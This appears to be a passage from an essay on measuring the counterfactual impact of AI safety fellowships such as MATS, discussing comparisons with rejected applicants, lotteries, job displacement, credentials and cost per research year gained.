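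When another reader raised a similar point, the evaluator answered that excellent applicants need the least help to enter the field, so the programme may make more difference to marginal participants. This is a good argument against crediting the programme with the strongest participants' whole careers, but a weaker one against crediting it with speeding up their entry. If someone four times as productive as the marginal participant enters six months sooner, the field gains as much as if the marginal participant had entered two years sooner.

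Differences in how selective mentors are could help with this problem. In the winter of 2023–24, some MATS mentors accepted 33% of their applicants and others only 2.6%. The most popular mentors must have turned down people whom other mentors would have accepted, and some applicants with perfect scores on the programming test didn't get a place. Comparing such rejected applicants with accepted fellows who had similar records would give some evidence about stronger candidates, though probably not about the very best, since almost any mentor would choose them.

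Assigning a few places by lottery would give more reliable evidence. One reader suggested telling applicants about the lottery beforehand and giving the losers a certificate saying they had qualified. The certificate would make the lottery less unfair and give them some of the value of being selected, so comparing them with the winners would mostly measure the effect of the fellowship itself. This wouldn't solve Kidd's problem with mentors who want their first-choice applicants.

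### Jobs that the rejected applicants would have taken

Even a perfect comparison of accepted and rejected applicants can mislead if they compete for the same jobs. Suppose 200 equally good applicants compete for 100 jobs, so half of them would be hired without a fellowship. The fellowship accepts 100 of them, and employers then hire 70 fellows and 30 rejected applicants. The comparison would show a gap of 40 hires, but only 20 more fellows were hired than the 50 expected without the fellowship. Those 20 took jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have had, so the total number of people in the field is unchanged.

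A well-known fellowship could help people enter sooner because employers trust it. In the 2024 survey, 38% of MATS alumni said the programme had given them credentials that helped them when applying for jobs, and 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills. Better skills improve the field's work, whereas a credential may only move its holder ahead of someone equally able. But credentials can also save employers from assessing hundreds of applicants and let them fill a post sooner.

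Comparing fellows with rejected applicants can also understate a fellowship's effect. If a fellow founds an organisation that hires people the fellowship rejected, both groups enter the field sooner, and the gap between them shrinks even though the fellowship has done more good. One reader pointed out that many AI safety jobs don't exist yet when fellows start their training, so a programme may help to create the jobs its alumni later fill.

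To find out which of these is happening, researchers would have to ask employers. The evaluator suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. Employers' records could also show how long posts stay empty and how often they are readvertised. The answers would be less reliable if managers wanted to please a programme that sends them good candidates, so someone independent should ask the questions.

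With both kinds of evidence, a funder could correct the area between the curves. Suppose employers say that, for 60% of programme A's 65 research years, they would have immediately hired someone equally good who would not otherwise have worked in AI safety. For the remaining 40%, the post would have stayed empty until the fellow was ready. The field then gains about 26 research years. If the programme costs $1 million, that is about $38,000 per research year gained, instead of the $15,000 estimated from the curves alone.
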